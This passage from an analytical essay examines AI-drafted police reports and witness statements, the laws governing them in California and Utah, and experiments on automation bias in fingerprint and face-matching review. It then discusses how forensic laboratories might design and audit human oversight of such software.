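| First draft | Kept as long as the final report | No rule |
| Audit trail | Who used the AI, and which recordings went into the report | No rule |
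| Vendor's use of data | Only for the agency's purposes or under a court order, with access allowed for fixing and improving the system | No rule |
| Agency policy | Must require the disclosure and signature | Must also list permitted tools and tasks, explain the importance of review and warn of discipline |

A Utah officer certifies only that a review took place, while a California officer also vouches for the facts, some of which the officer may be unable to confirm. If a neighbor says she heard three shots, the officer can confirm that she said so but not that there were three shots.

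California's retention rule covers only the "first draft", which the law defines as the initial document produced solely by AI. If an officer asks the program for a second version, the department may not have to keep that version. The law also says a draft is not the officer's statement, which protects the officer from a lawyer who presents the program's mistake as something the officer said. One version of the bill would have required the audit trail to identify whoever changed the report, but the final law does not. Comparing the saved draft with the signed report will therefore show the changes but may not show who made them.

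Neither law helps much with laboratory reports. California's definition of AI does not cover a program that drafts a DNA report from a case file. Utah's term "law enforcement record" might include that report if the laboratory belongs to a police agency, but the laboratory could still delete the draft. Neither law specifies what a judge should do with a report that breaks the rules.

A Utah senator tried to go further in 2026. As introduced, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have made agencies publish which safety settings they used, such as requiring a minimum amount of editing or inserting obvious errors into drafts, which would expose an officer who signed without reading. A later version focused on publishing the agency's policy. According to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), the Senate passed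 the bill without opposition, but the House struck its enacting clause on 6 March, which killed the bill. In Wyoming, police in three cities were testing AI for reports and evidence in August 2026, and no state law specifically required them to disclose its use in a report or save the draft.

### Do the drafts save time, and are they accurate?

Axon calls Draft One "a force multiplier" and claims it halves the time officers need to write a report, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). Its advertising has also quoted a Colorado police department that reported an 82% cut. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former officer, says in Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* that this figure came from officers' own estimates.

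*No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial of report-drafting software in the patrol division of a medium-sized police department. Adams expected the software to save time, but the trial, with a sample of 85, found no improvement in writing speed. Officers' impressions of the time saved can be misleading. In a survey after a randomized trial at one department, 48% of the officers who had used an AI report writer said that it saved time. EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months because reviewing the drafts used up much of the time saved.

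A large time saving would be worrying in any case. Suppose an officer needs 30 minutes to write a report about an incident with 20 minutes of recording. If the program drafts the report instantly and the officer checks the draft by replaying the recording once, the officer can save at most 10 minutes. An 82% cut would leave about five minutes, which is too short to replay the recording, so the officer could only check the draft against memory.

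The best evidence on accuracy is an experiment that Adams and colleagues published in 2026. They asked 92 experienced police supervisors to rate 80 reports. Officers had drafted 20 of these with Draft One, but the researchers did not tell the supervisors which. The supervisors could identify the AI-assisted reports no better than chance. They approved about 22% of reports in both groups, but rated the AI-assisted ones lower for accuracy. The ACLU quotes Adams's estimate that the difference would move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th.

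The result is suggestive but not conclusive. The ratings measured how accurate the reports seemed, and nobody counted errors against the recordings. The p-value for accuracy was 0.038, which is weak evidence when a study tests six ratings, because one may look significant by chance. All six estimates favored the reports written without AI, but the same supervisors gave all the ratings, so the ratings were probably not independent. If AI made no difference, the probability of all six pointing the same way was therefore probably higher than the 3% (2 × (1/2)⁶) expected for independent ratings. Newer programs may also write better reports, especially if they can use the picture.

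The ACLU's main objection is that reading a draft can contaminate an officer's memory of the event, a problem it argues no improvement in the technology can solve, even in theory. Milne writes in *Should AI be helping police with their inquiries?* that one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology is that inaccurate information changes what witnesses later recall. An officer who reads "I saw the suspect drop a pistol" might sincerely remember a pistol by the time of the trial. The ACLU may be too pessimistic about remedies, though. Officers could record a short account of their own before opening the draft, which would at least preserve what they remembered beforehand.

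Prosecutors have mostly asked for care and disclosure. The prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, warned police to "be cautious" (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*). A group of reform-minded California prosecutors supported SB 524. The public defenders who sponsored the bill argued that prosecutors rely almost entirely on police reports when they file charges, so an error in a draft can become the basis of a case before anyone questions it.

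The Peace Officers Research Association of California, which represents police officers, opposed the bill. It feared that a label on every page would make honest reports look unreliable, and that defense lawyers would exploit the label. They probably will, but a lawyer needs to know that the officer used the program to ask whether the officer corrected its draft. The association also worried about the cost of storing drafts and that officers might break the rules by using a spell-checker. The law defines AI narrowly, which largely resolves the worry about spell-checkers.

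### Experts who sign what AI wrote

Courts have already excluded evidence from experts who signed AI-written work without checking it. *In re Celsius Network LLC* (2023) was the bankruptcy of a cryptocurrency lender, and one side's expert had to value the company's token. He instructed an AI program to write the report, and it finished within 72 hours, while a person would have needed more than 1,000. The report did not cite the facts and data behind its opinions, and the expert had not reviewed the source material. The judge excluded the report because the methods used to produce it were unreliable, but let the expert testify because he knew enough about the subject himself.

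In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), an expert on AI and misinformation used AI to help draft a declaration about deepfakes for a federal court in Minnesota, and signed it under penalty of perjury. The declaration cited academic articles that did not exist. The judge excluded his testimony and wrote that the failure to verify had shattered his credibility. He could probably have defended his opinions well, but his signature was not reliable evidence that he had checked the references.

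Another judge allowed an expert's use of ChatGPT in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, a 2025 case about a tool with a detachable head. The expert had used the program to confirm conclusions he had already reached, and there was no sign that it had invented anything.

All three courts had an expert to evaluate under Rule 702, so none needed the proposed Rule 707. But a testifying expert can still sign a report containing sentences nobody has checked.

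English civil courts require more of an expert who signs a report. The expert must make clear which facts are within their own knowledge, confirm that those facts are true, and confirm that the opinions are their own. This would have helped with the Celsius report, because the expert would have had to identify which facts he knew himself. It might not have caught the invented articles in *Kohls*, since an expert can honestly hold an opinion and still cite a source that does not exist.

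### English witness statements

A witness statement is harder to draft with AI because it is supposed to be in the witness's own words. Practice Direction 57AC makes this a rule for trial statements in England's business and property courts. Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* discusses a case in which the court could not be sure that statements met this standard and treated them with caution. The firm warns that once someone has used AI, a court may be unable to tell cosmetic edits from changes of substance.

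New English rules proposed in 2026 would depend on whether AI was used for "generating content". CMS, another law firm, expects disputes about that phrase and advises against using AI for any witness statement until clearer guidance appears. The difficulty is that a program can change evidence while appearing only to tidy it. For example, changing "he sort of pushed me" to "he pushed me" corrects the style but also removes the witness's doubt.

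Police in Hertfordshire tested software that drafts statements from victims of domestic abuse. The program, described in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025), turned the audio of a video interview into a draft in two to three minutes. An officer checked the draft and agreed on a final version with the witness, who signed it. The drafts used words that witnesses do not normally use and contained small omissions and errors, including details the AI had invented. The program helped officers who found writing difficult, but experienced officers wrote better statements without it. Extra checks offset some of the time saved, and Adams cites an increase of 18.5 minutes per incident. The evaluation covered only the first version of the program, which its developers have since revised.

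When software drafts a witness's statement, the witness knows what happened, while the officer knows how the program works and has checked the draft. The witness therefore cannot vouch for both the events and the drafting by signing alone. A distressed witness may also accept a fluent draft because it seems more official than what they said.

By August 2026, forces in England and Wales had been told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements, according to Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026). A Derbyshire detective was under criminal investigation for allegedly using a chatbot to produce paperwork meant to influence charging decisions, and several rape convictions were under review. Alex Murray, who heads the national center Police.AI, said the technology must be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt", according to IBTimes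 UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*. That standard is for a verdict on all the evidence, so a police force would still need to decide what error rate it would accept in a draft and how serious those errors could be.

### Linking each fact to its source

Checking a draft is easier if the program shows where each fact came from. *CHARLIE* (Carneiro, Meirelles and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with this feature at the forensic institute of the civil police in Brazil's Federal District. The system runs on the institute's own computers and extracts facts from large collections of reports.

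CHARLIE first divides the documents into short passages. It then searches for each fact in each document separately, so finding M facts in N documents takes N × M searches. Each search retrieves 100 passages and keeps the 25 that seem most relevant. A language model extracts the answer, and the system stores it with a link to the source. If the model finds no answer, the system records an explicit blank instead of a guess. A further check looks for missing or inconsistent entries before the system assembles a table or summary. The logs record the searches and intermediate results, and analysts review the output before using it.

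A laboratory could draft the report on the pistol in a similar way. The likelihood ratio of 10,000 would link to the DNA program's output, and the assumption of three contributors would link to the analyst's notes. The analyst could open each source and compare it with the draft. With links like these, the expert in *Kohls* would have discovered the invented articles as soon as the expert tried to open them.

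A source link is less useful for finding omissions. Carneiro and colleagues acknowledge that the system may leave a blank when its search misses a relevant passage. If nobody asks about a particular test, there may be no blank to investigate, so the analyst still has to check the case file.

Checking the links also takes time. The institute used CHARLIE on about 2,000 traffic accident reports in a year. Extracting six facts from each would produce 12,000 entries, and an analyst who spent 20 seconds on each entry would need about 67 hours. Checking a sample might be enough for accident statistics, but the analyst should open every link in a report that accuses one person. Carneiro and colleagues tested the system through case studies and have not yet measured its error rate, so the number of errors either approach would need to catch is unknown.

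### A certificate with three separate statements

A signature on a machine-drafted report can mean "I saw this", "I checked this" or "I adopt this". Someone who saw an event can testify about it from memory. Someone who checked a sentence can say what they compared it with, but may know nothing else about the event. Someone who adopts a conclusion accepts it as their own and becomes answerable for it.

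California's formula, "true and correct", runs these together. A drafter could separate them with a certificate like this one, which refers to numbered statements in the report:

> 1. Drafting: [program and version] drafted statements [numbers] from [recordings or files]. I wrote statements [numbers]. The first draft and any later machine drafts are saved at [location].
> 2. I saw this: Statements [numbers] describe what I personally saw, heard or did. I [did / did not] record my own account before reading the draft.
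> 3. I checked this: I compared statements [numbers] with [document and page, or recording and time]. They match the source. I do not claim to know from this check that the source is correct.
> 4. I adopt this: Statements [numbers] are my own conclusions. My reasons are [reasons]. I can explain them and will answer questions about them.
> 5. Every statement in the report appears in part 2, 3 or 4. I have listed known omissions and uncertainties at [location].
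>
> Name, role, signature, date and time

If nobody can honestly put a statement in any of the three groups, it should come out of the report. Two people can sign different parts, as the victim and the officer could have done in Hertfordshire. The pistol case shows how the groups would work:

| Statement | What the signer can attest | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "The man dropped something as he ran" | The officer saw it | Whether the officer had a clear view |
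| "The neighbor said she heard three shots" | The officer checked it against the recording | Whether there were three shots |
| "The program reported a likelihood ratio of 10,000" | The analyst checked it against the output | Whether the calculation was right |
| "The DNA supports inclusion, assuming three contributors" | The analyst adopts it | Whether there were four contributors |

The certificate takes longer than a single signature, and a busy officer could fill it in as carelessly as a robo-signer. But it would still give the defense something specific to test. If an officer claims to have checked a sentence against minute 14 of the recording, anyone with the recording can verify that claim. A department could reserve the full certificate for reports that support an arrest, a charge or evidence in court, and use a shorter one for minor matters such as a lost wallet.

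### Questioning an officer without the draft

Suppose the signed report contains the sentence "I saw the suspect drop a pistol", and the suspect says he dropped his phone. His lawyer plays the recording, in which the officer says only "something". If the department saved the draft, the lawyer can check whether the word "pistol" appears in it.

If the word "pistol" was in the draft, the program probably supplied it. The lawyer can ask whether the officer noticed the word, and whether the officer saw a pistol or just accepted a plausible sentence. If the draft had "object" instead, somebody changed it later, and the lawyer can ask who and why. The officer may have a good answer in either case, such as having seen the barrel under a streetlight.

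Without the draft, the officer can say that "pistol" was the program's mistake or that it came from memory, and the lawyer cannot disprove either. An honest officer also cannot prove that the word was a deliberate correction. Running the program again may not recreate the draft, especially if the vendor has updated the software. The recording can show that the officer did not say "pistol", but not how the word got into the report.

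Saving the draft is therefore worth the modest storage cost, but the defense also has to receive it. California's section requires agencies to keep the draft but doesn't specify when they must hand it over, so the ordinary disclosure rules determine the timing. The defense needs the draft early because most defendants never get to question the officer at trial. More than 95% of cases in the American criminal justice system end in plea bargains, according to an article by the law professor Andrew Ferguson, republished by The Good Men Project. A state that wants the draft to help these defendants should require the police to send it with the report, before the defendant has to decide whether to plead guilty.

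## Designing review that corrects errors

A saved draft helps a defense lawyer trace an error after it has reached a signed report, but a reviewer is supposed to catch it before then. The reviewer's success depends on how many results they examine, how many errors they recognize, and how many correct results they reject by mistake.

In a hypothetical example, a fingerprint program proposes 1,000 matches, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer examines all of them, catches 80% of the wrong matches and rejects 5% of the right ones. A hurried reviewer is just as careful with a random tenth of the matches but accepts the rest without looking.

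| | No review | Careful reviewer | Hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong matches accepted | 100 | 20 | 92 |
| Right matches accepted | 900 | 855 | about 896 |
| All matches accepted | 1,000 | 875 | about 988 |
| Share of accepted matches that are wrong | 10% | 2.3% | 9.3% |

The hurried reviewer achieves little more than no reviewer, although both reviewers may have signed 1,000 forms. A better choice of which tenth to review would help. If 60 of the 100 wrong matches were among the 100 with the lowest scores, reviewing only those 100 would leave 52 wrong matches among 950 accepted, or 5.5%. But close lookalikes get high scores, so a laboratory would first have to find out which scores its program gives to wrong matches.

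The 80% and 5% are assumptions, and experiments on real reviewers give a less tidy picture.

### Fingerprint examiners and ranked lists

The first experiment on automation bias in fingerprint work took place during ordinary casework. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, sent 23 qualified examiners candidate lists for 160 marks of medium or low quality. The examiners thought they were working on real cases. Each list had 10 or 20 candidates, and about half of the lists contained the matching print, which the researchers had placed at or near the top or bottom.

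The examiners missed 502 of the 1,832 true matches, or 27.4%, by excluding them or calling them inconclusive. Position alone made no significant difference, with about 26% missed at both the top and the bottom of the list. But examiners spent longest on the first candidate, and when they compared prints quickly, they were more likely to miss a match lower down. The abstract of the published version, *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012), states the effect on missed matches without limiting it to quick comparisons.

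False identifications were rare, at 49 in 55,200 comparisons, and clustered at the top of the lists. Some occurred even though the true match was further down, which Dror and Wertheim regard as evidence of bias. But examiners could have chosen those candidates for their resemblance rather than their rank. Dror and Wertheim describe moving the matching print but not shuffling the others, so the wrong candidates at the top were probably also the closest lookalikes.

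A newer experiment is more reassuring about lookalikes. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports a test of 156 examiners, who each compared 100 pairs of prints taken from searches of the FBI's very large database. When the prints came from different people, the examiners wrongly matched them 0.2% of the time, and one examiner made most of those errors. The researchers found no sign that the larger database had raised this rate since an earlier FBI study. Of the true matches, the examiners identified 62.6%, wrongly excluded 4.2%, and called the rest inconclusive or unsuitable for comparison. Because the examiners judged each pair separately, the experiment does not show whether a ranked list would have misled them.

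An examiner also cannot pick someone the program has left out. CSAFE (2025), an American research center for forensic statistics, reports a blind test in which the right person appeared in a fingerprint system's top ten 41.7% of the time, compared with the 53.4% expected from the quality of the prints. If examiners then missed 27.4% of the matches in front of them, as in the 2011 experiment, they would identify about 30 people in 100 searches. This estimate is rough because the test and the experiment used different prints and laboratories. Still, most lists may not include the right person, so an examiner has to be willing to reject every candidate.

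### Choosing a face from a list

People are much worse at choosing faces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested Australian passport staff on lists of eight faces that software had picked from a passport database. The right person was in half of the lists, usually in a photograph taken several years earlier, and participants had 18 seconds for each list.

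Staff who checked such lists as part of their daily work answered correctly 48.1% of the time, and untrained people 47.6%. Answering "not here" to every list would have scored 50%. Seven specialist examiners scored 69.1%. They chose the wrong face less often than the others but missed the right one just as often. Accuracy was unrelated to years of employment, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

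A rule that requires "an experienced officer" to review face searches therefore guarantees little. White and colleagues suggest selecting reviewers by testing them on the task. The 18-second limit may have lowered the specialists' performance, since a forensic examiner can spend weeks on one comparison.

Three years later, another experiment gave examiners more time. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018), 184 people rated 20 difficult pairs of faces. Trained forensic examiners did best as a group, but the newest of four neural networks scored above their median. Individual accuracy varied widely in every group, from about 50%, which is close to guessing, to 100%, according to the Australian university UNSW (2018). David White, a UNSW researcher who worked on the study, called this a problem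 because courts commonly hear from only one examiner.

Phillips and colleagues also averaged the ratings of several examiners, which improved accuracy and raised the scores of the weaker ones. One examiner combined with the best algorithm did better than two examiners, as Phillips explains in Neuroscience News' *Face Recognition Experts Perform Better with AI as Partners*. But the examiners had not seen the algorithm's answers. The researchers combined two separate judgments arithmetically, which is different from asking an examiner to approve a result that a program has already produced.

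Averaging helps when the people and the program make different mistakes. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) gives some reason to think they do. Forensic examiners, neural networks and "super-recognizers", people with an exceptional natural ability to recognize faces, reached similarly high accuracy in different ways. The examiners were slow and did not lean toward either answer, while the super-recognizers were fast, confident and more inclined to say "same person". If a laboratory pairs two super-recognizers, both may therefore make the same mistake.

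### Seeing the program's answer

Most human-in-the-loop rules have the reviewer see the program's answer before deciding. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how seeing such an answer affects people's judgments. They recruited 376 volunteers and analyzed the judgments of 343 on 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw each pair labeled "same person" or "different people" and believed the label came from a computer or another person. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and the rest saw the opposite label.

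Volunteers wrongly accepted 19% of the different-person pairs when the pairs had no label, 25% when they were labelled "same" and 17% when they were labelled "different". More volunteers distrusted other people's judgment than a computer's, but labels attributed to either source swayed them equally.

The researchers wanted to know whether the labels made people look less carefully. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say "same":

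d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

H is the share of same-person pairs that people accept, and F is the share of different-person pairs they wrongly accept. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means people distinguish the two kinds of pairs better, and a higher c means they demand more resemblance before saying "same".

The labels did not clearly change how well the volunteers could tell matching faces from non-matching ones (d′ was 1.24 after "same" and 1.38 after "different"), but c rose from 0.05 to 0.27. A "same" label led them to accept less resemblance as a match. Telling reviewers to pay attention would not address this. Difficult comparisons are probably the most vulnerable to this bias, since Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that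 an algorithm's decisions influenced people more when the faces wore masks.

Later experiments suggest that people do not simply defer to machines. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people viewed pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether they showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated program that was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%. Copying the program every time would have raised it to 92.3%, so they must have overruled many of its correct answers.

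Participants were also poor at catching the program's errors. On the six pairs it got wrong, they became less accurate after seeing its answer. Their accuracy fell by about 31% after ten-second views and about 45% after shorter ones, though six pairs are too few to establish whether less viewing time made the drop worse. Participants also could not look at the faces again after learning that the program disagreed with them, which a laboratory should allow.

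Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, used a program that made no mistakes on their 160 pairs of faces. Only 16 pairs showed different people, which is closer to the proportion at passport control than the usual 50%. The researchers told participants that the program was more than 99.9% accurate in similar tests, but nobody matched its perfect score. Participants who saw only "match" or "mismatch" leaned toward saying "match", and so were more likely to let an impostor through. Those who saw a similarity score had less of this bias, because they could tell when the program was near its threshold.

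Scores can also mislead reviewers, though perhaps less than biographical information about the candidates. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which 149 people compared a robber's face with three candidates, all of them innocent. Randomly assigned scores changed how similar the faces looked to participants but not whom they chose, while randomly assigned biographies did change the choice. Among participants who picked someone, 51.2% chose the man with convictions for similar crimes, and 22.6% chose the man who had served in the military. The score and biography tasks used faces of different races, so race could account for some of the difference between their results.

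Automation bias leads reviewers to accept some of a program's errors, but they also reject some of its correct answers. The participants in these experiments on labels, scores and program answers were members of the public, and trained examiners may do better. However, many people who run police face searches have no formal training in comparing faces, so the results may still apply to them.

### Evidence for each safeguard

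#### Judging before seeing the answer

Asking people for a judgment first does not stop them from changing it later, as the 2025 experiment showed. But it preserves an independent opinion, which a laboratory can average with the program's score or use to detect disagreement. Reviewers should also record how confident they are, because in the experiment by Hua and colleagues, people who had only guessed were much more likely to switch to the program's wrong answer than people who had been certain.

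A fingerprint examiner can mark the features of a crime-scene print before seeing any candidate the program finds. Dutch police examiners already see the candidate's print only after finishing this analysis, according to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023). This order stops them from "finding" features in a smudge because the clearer print has them. A DNA analyst can similarly record the number of contributors to a sample before seeing the suspect's profile.

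#### Shuffling the list and hiding scores

The Dutch police were also considering whether to shuffle the candidate list and remove the scores, but Gibb and Riemen wanted more research first. Dror and Wertheim point out that shuffling would be easy, but that the ranking may contain useful information and nobody had tested whether examiners make fewer mistakes without it.

Whether a laboratory should shuffle the candidates depends on the length of the list. With 10 candidates, an examiner can compare every one, so a random order does little harm. With 100, an examiner who gives up after 20 would reach the right person only one time in five if the order were random, but much more often if the program had put the most likely faces first. A laboratory could shuffle short lists and require a decision on every candidate before revealing the ranks. For a single pair of faces, the experiment by Mueller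 and colleagues suggests that a reviewer who will see the program's verdict should also see the score.

#### Withholding case information

The case for hiding a candidate's criminal record is stronger. The record has no bearing on whether two faces match, yet it changed people's choices in the 2025 experiment even though the researchers had assigned it at random. The case for hiding a confession is also stronger. If an examiner lets a confession influence the comparison, a jury that hears both the confession and the examiner's conclusion will count the confession twice.

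Some facts belong in the analysis, such as the fact that a suspect's brother also handled the pistol. A case manager who does no comparisons can hold the file and pass on only what affects the hypotheses. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* also suggests adding faces to the candidate list of people who could not have committed the crime, for example because they were already dead. If the reviewer picks one, the laboratory knows at once that the reviewer is wrong. The drawback is a longer list with more lookalikes.

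#### A second examiner

In the invented example, the careful reviewer left 20 wrong matches among 875. If a second reviewer of the same ability checked those 875 independently, 4 wrong matches would remain among about 816, or 0.5%. The second reviewer would also reject another 43 right matches. If the second reviewer knew the first one's answer and always agreed with it, all 20 errors would remain.

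The 2025 fingerprint study supports independent checking. Its 14,224 responses covered 300 pairs, so an average of about 47 examiners judged each pair. No two examiners made the same false identification, so a second examiner would very probably have caught each one. Different examiners did repeat 15% of the wrong exclusions, so a second opinion is less reliable for finding missed matches, and a laboratory that rechecks only identifications will not find any.

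The best second opinion on a face comparison may come from an algorithm, given Phillips and colleagues' findings on pairing one with a single examiner. A laboratory that uses one should keep the examiner from seeing the algorithm's answer until both judgments are recorded.

#### Time

Longer viewing times helped a little in the 2025 experiment. After seeing the program's answer, participants were right 77.6% of the time with two-second views and 79.8% with ten-second views. Among the fingerprint examiners studied in 2011, quicker comparisons were correlated with more missed matches, but the speed may not have caused the misses. A minimum viewing time would be easy to impose, but reviewers could evade it by leaving an image open while they read email.

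The staffing budget is a better indication of whether reviewers have enough time. If a proper comparison takes 10 minutes, 1,000 matches need about 167 hours. A laboratory that provides 17 hours gives reviewers about one minute per match, whatever its written procedure requires. Osborne, in *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence*, says reviewers need time, capability, authority, training and information. She also worries that they will lose the expertise to challenge a tool that usually seems right, so some review hours should go to comparisons that examiners make without the tool.

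#### Written reasons

None of these experiments tested whether writing down reasons reduces errors. It might, because an examiner who has to name three features that agree may notice that one of them does not. Examiners might also write stock sentences. Written reasons are useful to the defense either way, but a laboratory should not assume that they make the review more accurate.

If reviewers must give reasons only when they reject the program's answer, accepting it becomes easier than rejecting it. The form should therefore require the same explanation for either decision. It should also record any change the reviewer made after seeing the score, and the reason.

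### Overriding a validated likelihood ratio

A reviewer can only accept or reject a match, but an analyst who doubts a likelihood ratio could also replace it with another number. Suppose the DNA program reports 10,000 for the pistol, and an analyst with twenty years of experience with mixtures thinks 1,000 is closer to the truth.

Geoffrey Stewart Morrison, a forensic scientist at Aston University in England, is a leading opponent of such adjustments. In *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* (2022), he argues for replacing human perception and subjective judgment with measurements, relevant data and statistical models that laboratories have tested under the conditions of the case. People must still choose the hypotheses and the data, but they do so before the calculation, and the laboratory then reports the model's output.

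He argues that validation covers only the procedure that was tested. A laboratory that tests a program learns how often the program's ratios mislead. If an analyst then changes a ratio, the number in the report comes from a different procedure, the program plus this analyst, whose error rate the tests did not measure. The adjustment also allows bias back in, since the analyst may know that the suspect has confessed, and nobody else can repeat it to see whether they get the same answer.

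Calibration shows how much an adjustment can matter. If an analyst multiplies every calibrated ratio by some factor *a*, the limit on high ratios for non-contributors changes from 1/*k* to *a*/*k*:

P(reported ratio ≥ k | the person did not contribute) ≤ a/k

Raising ratios tenfold could therefore allow up to 1 in 1,000 non-contributors to reach a ratio of 10,000, compared with the previous limit of 1 in 10,000. Lowering ratios can also hurt the accused, although it may seem generous to them. If a suspect says that another man used the pistol, lowering that man's ratio weakens the evidence for the suspect's account.

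Defenders of an override reply that validation describes performance on test samples, while the analyst has to deal with the sample in the case. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic illustration in the 1950s. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. For the DNA analyst, the equivalent might be a contaminated control sample. Defenders can also cite the SWGDAM guidelines, which treat the software as an aid. Some statisticians, such as Franco Taroni, go further and regard every probability as a person's own judgment, so a program's output can inform the expert's likelihood ratio but cannot replace it.

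But people too often think they have found a broken leg that justifies overruling the formula. In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reviewed research on clinical predictions and concluded that experts who could overrule a statistical formula usually did worse than the formula alone. Similarly, participants in the face experiments rejected many correct answers from a program they knew was accurate.

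Morrison's case against letting analysts change the number is stronger than his opponents' case for it, but they are right that an analyst must be able to keep the number out of the report. Nearly all the good examples of overrides call for something other than substituting the analyst's own number. If the brother had the gun, the analyst should change the hypotheses and run the program again. If there may have been four contributors, the report should give the ratios for both three and four. If the control was contaminated, the laboratory should not report a ratio at all. An analyst who merely feels that a ratio of 10,000 is too high can ask for a second program to be run, or report the ratio and explain the doubt beside it.

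An analyst who can rerun the software could keep changing the inputs until the answer looks right. Keeping every run and the analyst's first count of contributors makes this visible. The laboratory also needs to settle these rules in advance. Osborne advises organizations to ask, before they adopt a tool, what happens when the human disagrees with the system.

A laboratory could also investigate the dispute by letting its analysts adjust ratios for samples whose contributors it knows, then comparing the calibration before and after. If the adjusted ratios were better calibrated, the adjustment would itself be a validated procedure, and Morrison's main objection would no longer apply to it.

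### When the software is more accurate than the reviewer

The careful reviewer in the invented example helped because the program was wrong 10% of the time. Suppose a new version proposes 1,000 matches and only 10 are wrong. The same reviewer catches 8 of the 10 errors but also rejects about 50 of the 990 correct matches. Review therefore increases the number of mistakes from 10 to about 52.

This can still be a good bargain, because a wrong match and a lost match do different harm. Let *p* be the share of proposed matches that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of right matches that the reviewer rejects. If a wrong match is *K* times as harmful as a lost one, review is worthwhile when:

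K × c × p > r × (1 − p)

*K* need only be above about 0.6 when 10% of matches are wrong, but it must be above 6 when 1% are wrong and above 62 when 0.1% are wrong. Many people would accept a factor of 6 when a wrong match could send someone to prison. A factor of 62 is harder to defend, especially since a lost match might have cleared an innocent suspect by pointing to someone else.

A laboratory can improve this trade-off by having a second examiner check the matches that the first reviewer rejects. In the 1% example, the reviewer rejects about 58 matches. Suppose a second examiner of the same ability checks those 58 without knowing what the first one decided, and the laboratory reinstates any that the second examiner accepts. About 4 wrong matches would get through and 2 or 3 right ones would be lost. That makes about 6 mistakes in all, fewer than the program would make alone, even though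 each examiner is less accurate than the program.

That result depends on the reviewers catching errors that the program missed. If the remaining errors are lookalikes so close that each reviewer catches only 40% of them, the total rises to about 11 mistakes, slightly more than the program makes alone. Mueller and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 between people's similarity ratings and the program's for pairs that showed the same person. People and software therefore agree only partly about which faces look alike, so each may be able to correct some of the other's errors. The experiment had too few different-person pairs to show whether this also holds for lookalikes, where correction matters most.

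A claim that software beats examiners also needs enough evidence. In October 2026, Magnet Forensics (2026), which sells digital forensic tools, announced a study that compared 20 trained examiners with its own system for judging whether videos are authentic. The test used 14 files. Even a system that judged all 14 correctly could have a true error rate of nearly 20%, so a test this small cannot justify removing the examiner. A laboratory would need many more files that resemble its own casework.

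Where good tests show that the software is more accurate than examiners, accuracy no longer justifies having someone repeat every comparison and make the final decision. It still justifies having people check what goes into the program, recognize cases unlike any in its tests, and look again when an independent opinion disagrees with the program. Someone must also know the facts that a comparison leaves out, such as that the man in the photograph was in prison on the night of the robbery. The detective who receives the match should find out these facts, not the examiner who made it.

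## Auditing human review and assigning responsibility for failures

A police force can give its examiners time, training and the power to reject a match, and still not know whether the examiners catch any errors. Rules that require human review rarely require anyone to check this.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

Ben Green (2021) objects to this gap in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others stress that the software only advises and the official decides, the reasoning behind labeling a face match "investigative lead only". The rest call for meaningful oversight by people who understand the software and can overrule it.

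Green finds two flaws in policies that require human oversight. First, on the available evidence, people cannot do what the policies ask of them. Second, if that oversight doesn't work, relying on it makes faulty or controversial software easier to adopt, because officials can answer any doubt about the program by pointing to the person who checks it. When the program causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. In Green's Detroit example, the officers who used a face search took the blame for a wrongful arrest, while the police chief and the software's vendors escaped it.

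Green would require an agency first to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not proceed without democratic approval. A police force that wanted to run face searches would therefore have to test its own examiners, with its own program, on pictures as poor as those from the shop camera. If they did no better than the passport staff who chose correctly from 48% of lists, the force could not present their review as a safeguard.

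Walter (2023) criticizes the EU's AI Act for ignoring that human supervisors may make mistakes, and would use supervisors only where someone has proved that they prevent harm in the given case. Walter cites an online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve a program's incorrect recommendations. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) questions the assumption, now common in American policy, that accountability survives as long as a person reviews the output.

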